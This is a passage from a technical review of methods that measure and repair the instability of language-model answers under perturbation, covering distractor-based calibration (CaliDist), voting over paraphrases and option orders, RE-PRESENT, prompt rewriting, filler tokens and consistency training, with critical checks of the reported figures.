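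| MMLU high-school statistics | 0.496 | 0.577 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.496 | 0.858 | 0.873 |

C3 has the highest average on every benchmark, but its lead over self-consistency ranges from 0.015 on FActScore to 0.079 on CommonsenseQA. The results vary more between individual models. On the statistics questions, C3 does worse than self-consistency for four of the 16 models, and its AUROC ranges from 0.49 for GPT-4.1-nano to 0.79 for Llama-3.1-405B.

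C3 also does worse than self-consistency on one measure for FActScore, the area under the precision–recall curve for wrong outputs (0.701 against 0.731). This measure is high when the lowest-scoring outputs include most of the errors and few right answers, so it matters to anyone using the score to find mistakes. C3 leads on this measure for the other five benchmarks.

C3 measures only how much the answers shift between the two conditions, so a model that guesses evenly among four options, with or without the added sentences, has a C3 of 1, the same as a model that is always right. The researchers call questions with low accuracy and high C3 "biased" and attribute the cluster of them in MMLU statistics to systematic misconceptions, but the models may have guessed on some of them. A simpler variant of the score avoids this problem by pairing each original answer with each perturbed one and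 counting how often they agree, which gives the guessing model 0.25. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.813, almost as high as C3's.

Some of the published numbers are also puzzling. On SimpleQA, C3 has a calibration error of 0.166, and the models seem to have answered at most about 22% of the questions correctly, so their average C3 can't have been much above 0.39. The formula would give scores that low only if neutral sentences nearly reversed a typical 90/10 split between two answers. The researchers probably rescaled the scores further, which wouldn't necessarily change the AUROC.

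The study's comparison with paraphrasing deserves little weight. On SVAMP, paraphrasing has an AUROC exactly 0.020 lower than self-consistency in all 16 models, a pattern that separate measurements would almost never produce. The study's smaller differences are best treated as tentative until someone repeats it.

### How much of the signal is difficulty

Hard questions tend to produce answers that are both wrong and unstable, so stability could predict correctness merely by showing which questions are hard. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 95% of answers right and 95% stable, and half are hard, with 30% right and 40% stable. Suppose that within each half, stable and unstable answers are equally accurate. Across all the questions, 76% of the stable answers are still right, compared with 35% of the unstable ones.

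Self-consistency also reflects difficulty, so comparing it with C3 roughly shows what the added sentences contribute. Self-consistency's margin over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) is 64% of C3's on CommonsenseQA and between 79% and 96% of C3's on the other benchmarks, so repeating the original question provides most of the signal. C3 also needs 60 answers per question, and a fair comparison would give self-consistency the same number.

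The remaining gain could still come from a better measure of difficulty. One test would compare stable and unstable answers to questions that other models get right equally often. Another would check whether, on the same question, models with steadier answers are more often right. The plots of stability against accuracy in *Is This Your Final Answer?* can't be used to test this, because the researchers first averaged each question's results over the 16 models.

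A measure of difficulty is useful for deciding which answers to check. These results don't establish the stronger claim that a stable answer reflects genuine knowledge.

### Lowering confidence with distractors

Neutral sentences put little pressure on an answer. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, instead try to talk the model out of its answer, and they lower its confidence according to how it reacts. They use three styles of distractor:

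- An assertion gives a wrong answer on someone's authority, as in "Wikipedia claims that the answer is" followed by an option the model did not choose.
- A probe asks, "Do you think the answer could be" that option?
- Sample corruption puts a misleading cue inside the problem, for example by adding "This should be the most likely answer" to one of the options.

An assertion added to the input is testimony, so it may give a model some reason to change its answer. This matters less for CaliDist than for a test of robustness, because CaliDist depends only on wrong answers changing more readily than right ones.

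The method creates at least one distractor for each option that the model did not choose. Let p be the model's confidence in its original answer, k the number of distractors, and p′(j) its confidence in whatever answer it gives with distractor j. Prediction instability, μ, adds up p′(j) for the distractors that changed the answer and divides by k. Confidence instability, δ, is the change in average confidence:

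δ = | p − average of p′(j) |

The reliability score combines them:

λ = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε)

The constant ε is 0.0000000001 and prevents division by zero. CaliDist then rescales λ to run from 0 to 10, using a separate set of about 200 questions with known answers, and computes

new confidence = p / (1 + exp(−β(λ − α)))

It chooses α and β to minimise the Brier score on the same 200 questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

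Suppose a model must decide whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and chooses "contradicts" with 90% confidence. A distractor suggesting "supports" leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the confidence to 80%. A distractor suggesting "neutral" changes the answer to "neutral", with 60% confidence. Then μ is 0.60 / 2 = 0.30, δ is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20, and λ is 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. Jawad and Caragea's illustrations use α = 2 and β = 1 and leave out the rescaling. Doing the same here gives a multiplier of 0.82 and a new confidence of 74%.

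The answer is still "contradicts". CaliDist repairs only the confidence, and it can only lower it, because the multiplier is always below 1.

### When every distractor succeeds

Now suppose that both distractors change the answer, each time with 90% confidence. This is as unstable as an answer can be, so the new confidence should be low. But μ is 0.90 and δ is 0, so λ is 0.10 / 0.0000000001, or one billion. The rescaling caps this at 10, which makes the multiplier almost exactly 1, so the confidence in the original answer stays at about 90% even though both distractors changed it.

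Jawad and Caragea state that λ falls to zero as prediction instability approaches 1, whatever happens to confidence. That is true only if δ stays well above zero. An appendix works through a similar case, but there the average confidence rises from 90% to 95%, so δ is 0.05, λ is 1 and the new confidence is 24%. A five-point difference in the model's confidence in its new answers thus moves the result from 90% to 24%. The appendices specify ε and the cap at 10, but neither solves the problem, because the cap gives an answer with δ near zero the highest possible reliability.

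The problem is smaller for models that are nearly always close to 100% confident. When such a model changes its answer every time, 1 − μ is also close to zero, which keeps λ well below its value for a stable answer.

Exact ties can also spoil the rescaling. If confidence does not change on even one of the 200 questions, λ for that question can be in the billions. Rescaling then shrinks ordinary values to almost zero, so nearly every answer gets the same multiplier. Ties are likely when models state their confidence in round numbers. This may be why all three distractor styles left Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated-confidence results on the HellaSwag benchmark exactly the same. Using μ and δ as two separate inputs to the fitted curve would avoid both problems.

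### What the lower calibration error means

Jawad and Caragea report that CaliDist reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 23% to 7% on average. They tested six models, from Gemma-3-4B to GPT-4o-mini, on up to seven classification benchmarks each. The improvement was largest when confidence came from token probabilities. When the distractors were assertions and the models stated their own confidence, ECE rose slightly for both commercial models, from 11.9% to 12.2% for GPT-4o-mini and from 12.7% to 13.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

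As with SPUQ, some of CaliDist's gain may come from lowering confidence scores overall. On HellaSwag, Qwen3-8B's confidence was almost 100%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. Giving every answer a confidence of 82% would remove nearly all of the calibration error and produce a Brier score of about 0.15. CaliDist reduced the Brier score from 0.184 to between 0.146 and 0.150, so nearly all of its improvement on this benchmark could have come from lowering every score by the same amount.

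Distractors did add some real information, as the AUROC results for the same model show.

| Benchmark | Original confidence | Self-consistency | CaliDist, assertions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI (scientific sentences) | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| PPDB (paraphrases) | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Self-consistency was close to guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because Qwen3-8B gave nearly the same answer every time. With a model like this, distractors can expose errors that resampling misses, but at an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.78, many errors still look as reliable as right answers.

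The calibration results also depend on the baseline. Unlike self-consistency, CaliDist learns from 200 questions with known answers. Two standard corrections that learn from the same 200 questions, isotonic regression and vector scaling, came much closer to CaliDist's results. With Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, CaliDist's ECE was 2.8% and isotonic regression's was 3.3%. On PPDB, CaliDist's ECE was 2.5% and vector scaling's was 3.7% in this comparison, but the paper's main results list 7.0% for what appears to be the same CaliDist setup, which would make it worse than both corrections. CaliDist's clearer advantage is that it doesn't need the model's probability for every option.

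On open-ended arithmetic, plain resampling (self-consistency) was the better choice for one of the two models tested. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, CaliDist had a slightly lower ECE than self-consistency (5.5% against 6.1%) but a much worse Brier score (0.141 against 0.078). Self-consistency can also correct a wrong answer by voting, which CaliDist can't do.

### What to do with a low score

A user can withhold a low-scoring answer or check it. Of 100 answers from the model at the start of this section, 80 are right. Perturbation flips 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones. Withholding those 18 raises accuracy from 80% to 88% on the answers that remain, but also removes 8 right answers. Checking all 18 and correcting the mistakes brings the number of right answers to 90. Checking 18 answers at random would find only about 4 mistakes.

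A user needs only a good ranking to choose which answers to check first. Calibration matters when the decision depends on the actual probability. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and withholding an answer does neither, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90%. If answers with an uncorrected confidence of 95% were right only 70% of the time, a model relying on that confidence would give answers it should withhold.

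Jawad and Caragea suggest this use for legal work. On ContractNLI, a test of understanding contracts, CaliDist cut the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence from 29.8% to 4.6%. They argue that a system could then safely withhold unreliable answers, but they did not report how accuracy changed as the system withheld more of them. A law firm would need that result, because a low ECE alone doesn't show which clauses to reread.

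In the example of 100 answers, 10 wrong answers survive every perturbation and look as trustworthy as the right ones. To find them, the user needs evidence from outside the model, such as a source document, a calculation or a person who knows the subject. Asking a model from a different family is an easier first check, since Tan and colleagues found that two models rarely make the same error. When the two disagree, the user still has to find out which one is right.

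## Repairing answers at the time of asking

Someone who can't retrain a model can still ask it several versions of a question and take the most common answer. This works when each version is more likely to produce the right answer than any particular wrong one, and when the versions don't all fail together.

Suppose a question has two options, and a model answers five versions of it independently, each with a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least three of the five answers are:

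10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Voting therefore raises the chance of a right answer from 70% to 84%. If each version has only a 40% chance of being right, voting lowers the chance to 32%. Adding more votes moves the first result closer to 100% and the second closer to zero. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, named after the French mathematician who published it in 1785.

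The average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show whether voting will help. A model with a 70% chance of answering each question correctly gains 14 points from a majority vote over five answers. A model that always gets half the questions right and has a 40% chance on each of the others also averages 70%, but voting lowers its accuracy to 66%.

When a question has more than two options, the right answer can win a vote without a majority, because the wrong votes can split. If a model gives the right answer to a four-option question 40% of the time and each wrong answer 20% of the time, a vote of five, with ties broken at random, is right 51% of the time. It would be right only 32% of the time if all the wrong votes went to one option.

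### When versions fail together

These calculations assume that the versions' errors are independent. Suppose that holds for only half the questions, and on the other half all five versions succeed or fail together. Voting can't help when they all succeed or fail together, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 84% = 77%, which halves the gain from 14 percentage points to 7. Even with an unlimited number of versions, voting would reach only 85%.

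A common summary of this loss is the effective number of votes. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, gives it as

N(eff) = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between errors. In the example above, ρ is 0.5 and five votes are worth 1.7. With ρ at 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6, and no number of votes is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3.

Measured correlations can be very high, even between different models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found that their votes amounted to about 2.2 independent ones. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three calls to language models for trading signals had a correlation of 0.96. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single call, compared with the 64.9% expected if the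 calls had been independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example of such errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of that shortfall must come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. The 87% is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that models rarely share stable errors, because it covers only questions that the models got wrong, and multiple-choice questions have few wrong options.

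A reported drop in accuracy from voting can also be larger than voting alone could cause. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports that majority voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's score on one test of checking altered mathematical solutions from 76.3% to 32.0%, and attributes the drop to voting reinforcing a mistaken rule. If these scores are plain accuracies, 68% of the votes went wrong. A majority vote goes wrong only when at most half the replies are right, so the replies were right at most 66% of the time on average, even if every reply was right in the other votes. That is below 76.3%, so the replies in the vote must have been worse than the single replies for some other reason, such as different sampling settings.

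Answers to different versions of a question should share many errors because they come from the same model. Changing the wording may reduce this overlap, but it may also make each answer less accurate, and voting on the answers helps only if the first effect outweighs the second. Nitarach tested this trade-off with gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level competition problems, using eight attempts per problem. Over 21 runs with identical prompts, the vote solved 39.3 problems on average. With three mixtures of four problem-solving instructions, such as working backwards or trying small cases, it solved 40, 40 and 38.

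Nitarach's scores show only that any effect of diversity was small, because each mixture was run once and identical runs ranged from 34 to 42. They do not support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes results worse. Nitarach also argues that the attempts' errors were already uncorrelated, because all nineteen estimates of ρ were negative. These estimates contain no information about the model, because the formula always gives −1/(N − 1) for N attempts when some succeed and others fail (−0.14 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three).

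### Moving the options around

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question is the case where voting has the clearest justification. Suppose a model's score for an option is the sum of a part c that depends on the option's content and a part b that depends on its position. Rotate four options until each has stood in every position once, and add up an option's scores:

total = 4c + b(A) + b(B) + b(C) + b(D)

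The position terms are the same for every option, so they cancel in the comparison. Real models won't follow this sum exactly, but any steady preference for a position will mostly cancel.

*Bits or permutations?* tested this on two very small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 300 questions from each of four benchmarks. Averaging the option probabilities over four rotations raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 67.4% to 71.2% for the larger one. The largest gain, from 35.1% to 47.8%, came when the smaller model's weights were stored in only 4 bits each, which strongly biased it toward some positions.

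One question was which items would be most useful at home in a power failure. The 4-bit model chose position A in all four rotations, whichever option was there, so counting votes would have produced a four-way tie. Averaging the probabilities gave "flashlights and extra batteries" 0.38 and the runner-up 0.24, because the model had favoured the right option a little more in every position. Averaging can therefore recover the right answer when counting votes can't. *Mind Your Format* (2024), which combined answers from several prompt templates, similarly found that counting votes did poorly on tasks with many classes.

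The averaged answers still depended on the order of the options. When the researchers repeated the procedure with the options reversed before rotating them, the two averages disagreed on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. For single orders, the figures were 42% and 28%. Using all 24 orders of four options would remove the remaining disagreement but require 24 times the computation, though *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to store and reuse the part that the orders share.

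The method has also had some success in a working system. *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions from scientific literature, initially chose the last option on 22 of 50 test questions. Voting over three orders of the options corrected four answers and changed no others, raising the score from 42 to 46. Four corrections are too few to establish the size of the benefit.

### Paraphrases, typing errors and repeated questions

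In *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) compared several ways of producing the votes. They took 400 questions from each of six benchmarks: MMLU, its translation into fourteen languages (MMMLU), questions with images (MMMU), Humanity's Last Exam, mathematics problems (Math500), and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Their main model was Claude 4.5 Haiku, run at a temperature of 0.75 with up to 200 words of reasoning.

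For paraphrasing, Haiku reworded each question several times in one extra call, then answered each rewording separately. For character noise, a program altered about 5% of the words by swapping, inserting or deleting letters. For self-consistency, Haiku answered the same question repeatedly. The researchers tried two, four and six versions or repeats, and used separate questions to choose the best number for each method and benchmark.

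| Source of the votes | Gain over one call, in points | 95% confidence interval | Questions on which the answers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.79 | 0.88 to 2.71 | 27.4% |
| Character noise | 1.25 | 0.25 to 2.21 | 37.8% |
| Identical question | 0.92 | 0.04 to 1.79 | 22.8% |

The disagreement figures use four versions and leave out the film reviews, where nearly every answer was right. Character noise caused the most disagreement but helped less than paraphrasing. On Math500, answers disagreed on 38.0% of questions with noise, against 8.3% with paraphrases. A changed letter in a formula can change the problem, so many of the extra answers were probably wrong. Variation helps a vote when it leaves each version about as easy to answer correctly as the original.

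The most important comparison for repair is between paraphrasing the question and repeating it unchanged. Paraphrasing did better on five of the six benchmarks, and the difference was significant in a test on the benchmark averages (p < 0.05). But the 0.87-point difference is only about 21 questions out of 2,400, and the two methods didn't always use the same number of calls in the main results. On MMMLU, which had one of the largest differences, the paraphrase vote used six versions and self-consistency used two. In an extended test on Math500, paraphrasing peaked at five versions, while self-consistency kept improving and had nearly caught up at ten.

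The paper's illustration is also weaker than it looks. An MMLU question gives four ways to complete the fragment "Tariffs and quotas". Haiku wrongly chose the one saying that they raise the amount of a product sold domestically. Two of four paraphrases asked specifically about domestic sales, and with those it correctly answered that tariffs and quotas lower the amount. The paper reports a vote of three to two for the right answer, but its own list shows the wrong answer for the original and the other two paraphrases, which makes the vote three to two for the wrong answer. The two successful paraphrases also narrowed the question rather than just rewording it, since another of the options concerns prices.

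Stronger models had less to gain on MMMLU, the only benchmark on which Kozodoi and colleagues tested all three Claude 4.5 models.

| Method | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 79.75% | 85.50% | 88.25% |
| Identical question, vote | 81.00% | 86.75% | 88.25% |
| Character noise, vote | 81.25% | 86.75% | 87.00% |
| Paraphrases, vote | 82.50% | 87.50% | 88.50% |

The gain for Opus is one question out of 400. Haiku with paraphrases also scored below Sonnet with one call, so the stronger model is worth considering first for anyone who can afford it. Using Sonnet or Opus to write Haiku's paraphrases made no clear difference.

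Kozodoi and colleagues calculate that paraphrasing gained about 1.5 times as much accuracy per extra dollar as self-consistency, and 1.9 times as much per extra call. They caution that a gain of one or two points in accuracy may not justify paying two to six times as much per question, and recommend the method mainly where a model's starting accuracy is between 40% and 80%.

Other results are less favourable to paraphrasing. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared one answer to the original wording with the majority answer over its paraphrases, in twelve combinations of model and reasoning mode. The majority answer was right less often in eight of them. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 73.7%, while Qwen-3 4B had the largest gain, from 35.7% to 38.6%. With about 400 questions or fewer per combination, most of these changes could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general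 benefit. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), where models labelled texts for social scientists, voting over ten reworded prompts raised GPT-4o mini's agreement score from 0.71 to 0.95. The paper warns that this doesn't necessarily make the labels more correct.

### RE-PRESENT: a second look at disputed questions

Most of the extra calls in a vote go to questions the model would have answered the same way without them. In *RE-PRESENT*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) make extra calls only on questions where several models disagree. They tested two groups of five open-weight models, one with 7 to 9 billion parameters each and one with 14 to 32 billion, on 1,000 questions from each of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The method has four steps.

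1. Each model reasons briefly and answers the original question. Its probability for option o is p(i, o), where i is the model. The score of an option is the sum of the logarithms over the five models: s₁(o) = Σ log p(i, o).
2. If at least four models chose the same answer, the option with the highest score is final. Otherwise the question counts as disputed. This happened on 2,027 of the 7,000 questions in the smaller group and 1,196 in the larger.
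3. Each model answers a disputed question twice more without seeing any earlier answer. One view keeps only the two options with the highest scores, in their original relative order. The other keeps all the options but reverses their order.
4. For the two leading options, the models' probabilities in each view are rescaled to sum to 1, and their logarithms give a second score: s₂(o) = Σ log p(i, v, o), summed over models i and views v. The final answer is the leading option with the higher value of s₁(o) + w × s₂(o). Separate training questions set w to 1 for both groups.

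Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so with w at 1 the method multiplies odds. Suppose the original answers favour X over Y by 3 to 1, the top-two view favours Y by 2 to 1, and the reversed view favours Y by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 3:1 × 1:2 × 1:3, or 1:2, so the answer changes to Y. Multiplication also gives very confident models a lot of influence. If there are only two options, a model that gives one of them a probability of 99.8% outweighs two models that each give the other 90%.

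The table shows average accuracy, including the questions that were not disputed.

| Evidence used | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, pooled | 80.31% | 86.67% |
| Plus two more samples of the original question | 80.47% | 87.13% |
| Plus one random reordering, average of three trials | 81.19% | 87.31% |
| Plus the top-two and reversed views | 81.51% | 87.46% |
| *Oracle: at least one original answer right* | 92.93% | 95.40% |

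The two views added roughly 80 correct answers out of 7,000 for the smaller models and 55 for the larger ones. The second row shows that extra computation alone accounts for little of the gain for the smaller models but more than half of it for the larger ones. The third row suggests that the choice of views isn't critical, since a single random reordering did nearly as well with half as many extra calls. The full method used 43% more tokens than the original answers for the smaller models and 28% more for the larger ones.

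Stable answers were again more likely to be right. On disputed questions, the smaller models' original answers were right 51.6% of the time if they stayed the same in the top-two view and 25.7% if they changed. For the reversed view, the figures were 53.6% and 27.6%. Answers that changed in both views were right 20.3% of the time, and even those that stayed the same in both were right only 60.5% of the time. The larger models showed almost the same pattern.

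The errors in the two views had a correlation of 0.34 for the smaller models and 0.39 for the larger, low enough for a second view to help. The gains came mainly from close votes. When the smaller models split three to two, accuracy rose from 57.1% to 63.5%. When all five agreed, asking again made almost no difference, although the agreed answer was wrong 4.5% of the time. Unanimous and four-to-one votes together account for about a third of the smaller models' original errors, which the method leaves unchanged.

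An oracle that picks the right answer whenever at least one of the five models has given it would score 12.6 points above the pooled answers in the smaller group and 8.7 points above them in the larger. RE-PRESENT closes about a tenth of that gap. Some of the gap comes from lucky guesses rather than recoverable knowledge. If five models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 76% of the time, and the oracle would get credit each time.

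### Rewriting the prompt instead of voting

If the prompt contains mistakes, correcting them may work better than voting among answers. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* on Llama 3 8B and the older, smaller Flan-T5 Large. The models had to judge grammar, judge the sentiment of film reviews, and decide whether a sentence answers a question.

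Researchers used a search to find damaging changes to the instruction, including character edits such as "Evaluane the sentiment" and word replacements such as "Estimating the emotion". In self-denoising, the model sees examples of damaged and repaired instructions, rewrites the damaged one and then does the task. Ensembling instead samples several rewrites with the same prompt and takes a vote over the answers they produce.

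| Method | Accuracy lost, word changes | Accuracy lost, character changes | Average share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 17.4% | 7.7% | – |
| Ensembling | 13.0% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| One rewrite | 13.0% | 1.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeated rewriting, up to five times | 12.5% | 1.5% | 44.3% |
| Repeated rewriting by a model trained for it | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59.2% |

Each loss here is a share of the accuracy with the undamaged instruction. A single rewrite beat ensembling overall, but only because it did better on character changes; on word changes the two did equally well. This is probably because a misspelling has an obvious correction, while a word change such as "Estimating the emotion" is readable English that gives the model little to correct. Both methods rely on rewriting, so the experiment compares one repair with a vote over several randomly sampled repairs. It doesn't show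 that rewriting would beat paraphrasing when the question is undamaged, as in Kozodoi and colleagues' tests.

Rewriting a noisy question can restore only what the model can still recover from it. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) inserted stray characters into school arithmetic problems. Qwen3-30B solved 94.1% of the clean problems and 43.4% of those with the lightest noise. Instructing the model to remove the noise raised the latter figure to 66.0%. At the next level of noise, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 4.7% to 9.5%.

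A rewrite can also introduce a new fault. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes rewrites of programming tasks that delete constraints or add new requirements. Its method returns to the original prompt whenever the rewrite changes too much. This safeguard catches drastic rewrites but would miss a small edit that reverses a condition.

Voting and rewording do little against a false document in the prompt, because every version still contains it. In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) instead trained a small classifier to screen documents before the main model reads them. When the classifier detects misleading evidence mixed with good evidence, the system declines to answer. The paper reports improvements of up to 69.4 points over an unmodified model, counting these refusals as correct. The method prevents some wrong answers, but the user still has to search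 again or find a way to remove the bad document to get a right one.

### Irrelevant text as an aid

Adding irrelevant text sometimes corrects an answer, and Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that the right kind of text can raise accuracy overall. They inserted a long row of slashes between the system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions, and the question. All six models they tested did better on two sets of mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 72.3% to 74.6% on MATH-500, and Llama-3.1-8B from 41.8% to 42.1%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-32B improved from 17.6% to 22.8%, a gain of between one and two problems.

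They trace the effect to the first layer of the model. The slashes take a little attention away from the real words, and because they are identical they all contribute nearly the same information. The output of attention for each real word becomes

new output = λ × old output + a nearly constant shift

with λ slightly below 1. This change leaves fewer of the first MLP's internal values close to zero. Digits and mathematical operators have an unusually high share of such values, so Shi, Wan and colleagues suggest that the change strengthens the model's representation of them. They then produced a similar change directly, without any slashes, by moving some near-zero values outwards. Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.0% to 45.8%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 72.4% to 73.4%.

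The gains depended heavily on the position, type and number of inserted tokens. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slashes between the system prompt and the question gave 75.0% accuracy on MATH-500 in one test. Placing them at the very beginning gave 69.6%, and placing them at a random point gave 51.2%. When the slashes came at the end, the model just repeated them and scored zero. Replacing the slashes with question marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 69.6%, but question marks worked better than slashes for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Inserting too many tokens sharply reduced accuracy, and inserting a random sentence hurt performance. Shi, Wan and colleagues describe the effect as potentially unstable.

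The gains may also be smaller than reported. When comparing slashes and question marks, the researchers tried several lengths and kept the best result. If ten settings were equally good, the best of the ten would still score about 1.5 standard errors above average by chance. Three of the paper's tables also give different figures for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 without added tokens (41.8%, 43.0% and 35.4%). That spread is larger than any gain the paper reports from meaningless tokens on this benchmark. A convincing test would fix the symbol, length and position in advance and use new problems.

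Adding filler after the question has better support, though it solves a different problem. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered mathematics problems without written reasoning. Adding filler such as a row of numbers before the answer raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%, far more than chance would explain. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar gains in open-weight models, but only when the filler came between the question and the answer. It did not help when placed before the question, as Shi, Wan and colleagues had done.

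Position probably matters because a model processes each token using only the text before it. Tokens after the question give the model extra positions at which to work on the problem, which tokens before it can't do because the model hasn't processed the question yet. Repeating the question helps for a related reason, since the model processes the second copy with the whole first copy available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that repetition won 47 of 70 tests and lost none when models answered without reasoning. With reasoning on, the effect ranged from neutral to slightly positive, so a user who can let the model reason has little to gain from repetition.

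### Keeping only the helpful flips

Adding made-up words to a question corrects some answers and spoils others in nearly equal numbers, and so far nothing predicts which will happen on a given question. Suppose a model gets 70 questions out of 100 right, and the added words correct 8 of its wrong answers and spoil 8 of its right ones. Someone with the answer key could keep the better answer each time and score 78. A user without the key would see two different answers to each of those 16 questions and couldn't tell which was right.

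If a rule picks the right answer on a fraction q of those 16 questions, the score is 62 + 16q. Tossing a coin gives 70, the same score as never adding the text. A rule that is right two times out of three gives about 73. To beat 70, the rule needs some signal that separates good changes from bad ones.

RE-PRESENT gets a signal of about that quality by pooling five models' probabilities over several views. On three-to-two splits, its second look corrected 13.1% of the smaller group's answers and turned 6.7% from right to wrong, so about two out of three changes in correctness were improvements. Xiong and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide which model to trust on each question, using the models' confidence and their stability across views. The classifier was right on 56.5% of the smaller group's disputed questions, and pooling was right on 58.9%.

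An outside check can provide a much better signal. For a program, the user can run tests and keep a version that passes. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write 100 solutions to each programming task in a set. At least one solution was correct on 82.1% of the tasks when the prompt stayed the same, and on 89.9% when the researchers varied the problem-solving instructions. The figure was 81.6% when they added grammatical but irrelevant text, so that didn't help even with a check available.

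Varying the wording of a question can help when a checker selects the answer, even if it wouldn't help a majority vote. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each of ten attempts, it will succeed at least once 65% of the time. Suppose instead that it gets ten different wordings, two of which give it a 50% chance and the other eight none. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success rises to 75%. A checker would find any correct answer, while a majority vote would usually reject it because at least eight of the ten answers would be wrong. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of varied prompts can disappear under majority voting.

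For mathematics, however, they counted a problem as solved if any attempt matched the answer key. That measures what could be found with a perfect checker, which a user facing an unsolved problem doesn't have. In Nitarach's competition runs, the vote over eight attempts solved an average of 39.3 out of 50 problems. A separate analysis, posted by the competition's hosts, found that at least one of twenty attempts by the same model was right on about 45.5 of the 50 problems in the private set. Nitarach attributes this kind of gap to right answers that the model produced but the vote discarded, though the extra attempts probably account for some of it here.

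A user could instead test different added texts on questions with known answers and keep using the best one. This works when a change has a similar effect across questions, as with correcting typing errors or balancing the positions of the options. It doesn't work for made-up words, because a text that corrects the answer to one question may spoil the answer to the next, and the average effect on new questions is close to zero.

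## Repairing the model by training on perturbed versions

Voting across perturbed versions requires extra model calls for every question. Training takes more compute at the start, but afterwards one call per question is enough. The training has to target instability specifically, because ordinary post-training can make answers less stable. Masking or steering a model's internal states repairs only some failures. Before training on perturbed versions, a researcher must decide what the model should answer when its answers differ across versions.

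Suppose the correct answer to a question is A. A model answers B to the original wording and one paraphrase, but A to three other paraphrases. The researcher can train the model to give the same answer to all five versions, with the answer in the key (A), the model's answer to the original wording (B), or its most common answer (A) as the target.

Using the answer key assumes that a key exists and that the perturbation has not changed the correct answer. A careless paraphrase can make a correct label wrong. The model may also learn the perturbation instead of the skill, as when Jia and Liang's retrained reading system learned to ignore the last sentence.

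Using the model's clean answer as the training target requires no answer key, but it is the better target only if clean versions produce better answers. In the example, it would teach the model an error. It would also restore every mistake that a perturbation had corrected. Made-up words correct about as many answers as they spoil, so this training could remove all the flips they cause without changing average accuracy. A model that learns to answer as if the added text were absent may also ignore text it needs.

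Training on the majority answer doesn't require an answer key either. Like majority voting, it relies on the model answering most versions correctly. If most versions produce the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the training label.

### Flip-Flop Consistency

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on majority answers. They used eleven classification datasets with two to four possible answers per question. The tasks included judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story. Published templates supplied 4 to 15 versions of each question. The method has four steps.

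1. The model scores every possible answer under every version, and the highest score counts as its choice. If one answer wins more than half of the versions, it becomes the label. Otherwise the method skips the question.
2. Training makes the label more probable under every version.
3. Among the versions that chose the label, the method takes the most confident ones (between two and seven, depending on the dataset) and averages their probabilities. It pulls all the other versions, including the dissenters, towards that average.
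4. It also pulls the confident versions towards one another.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = λ × C + w × F + β × J

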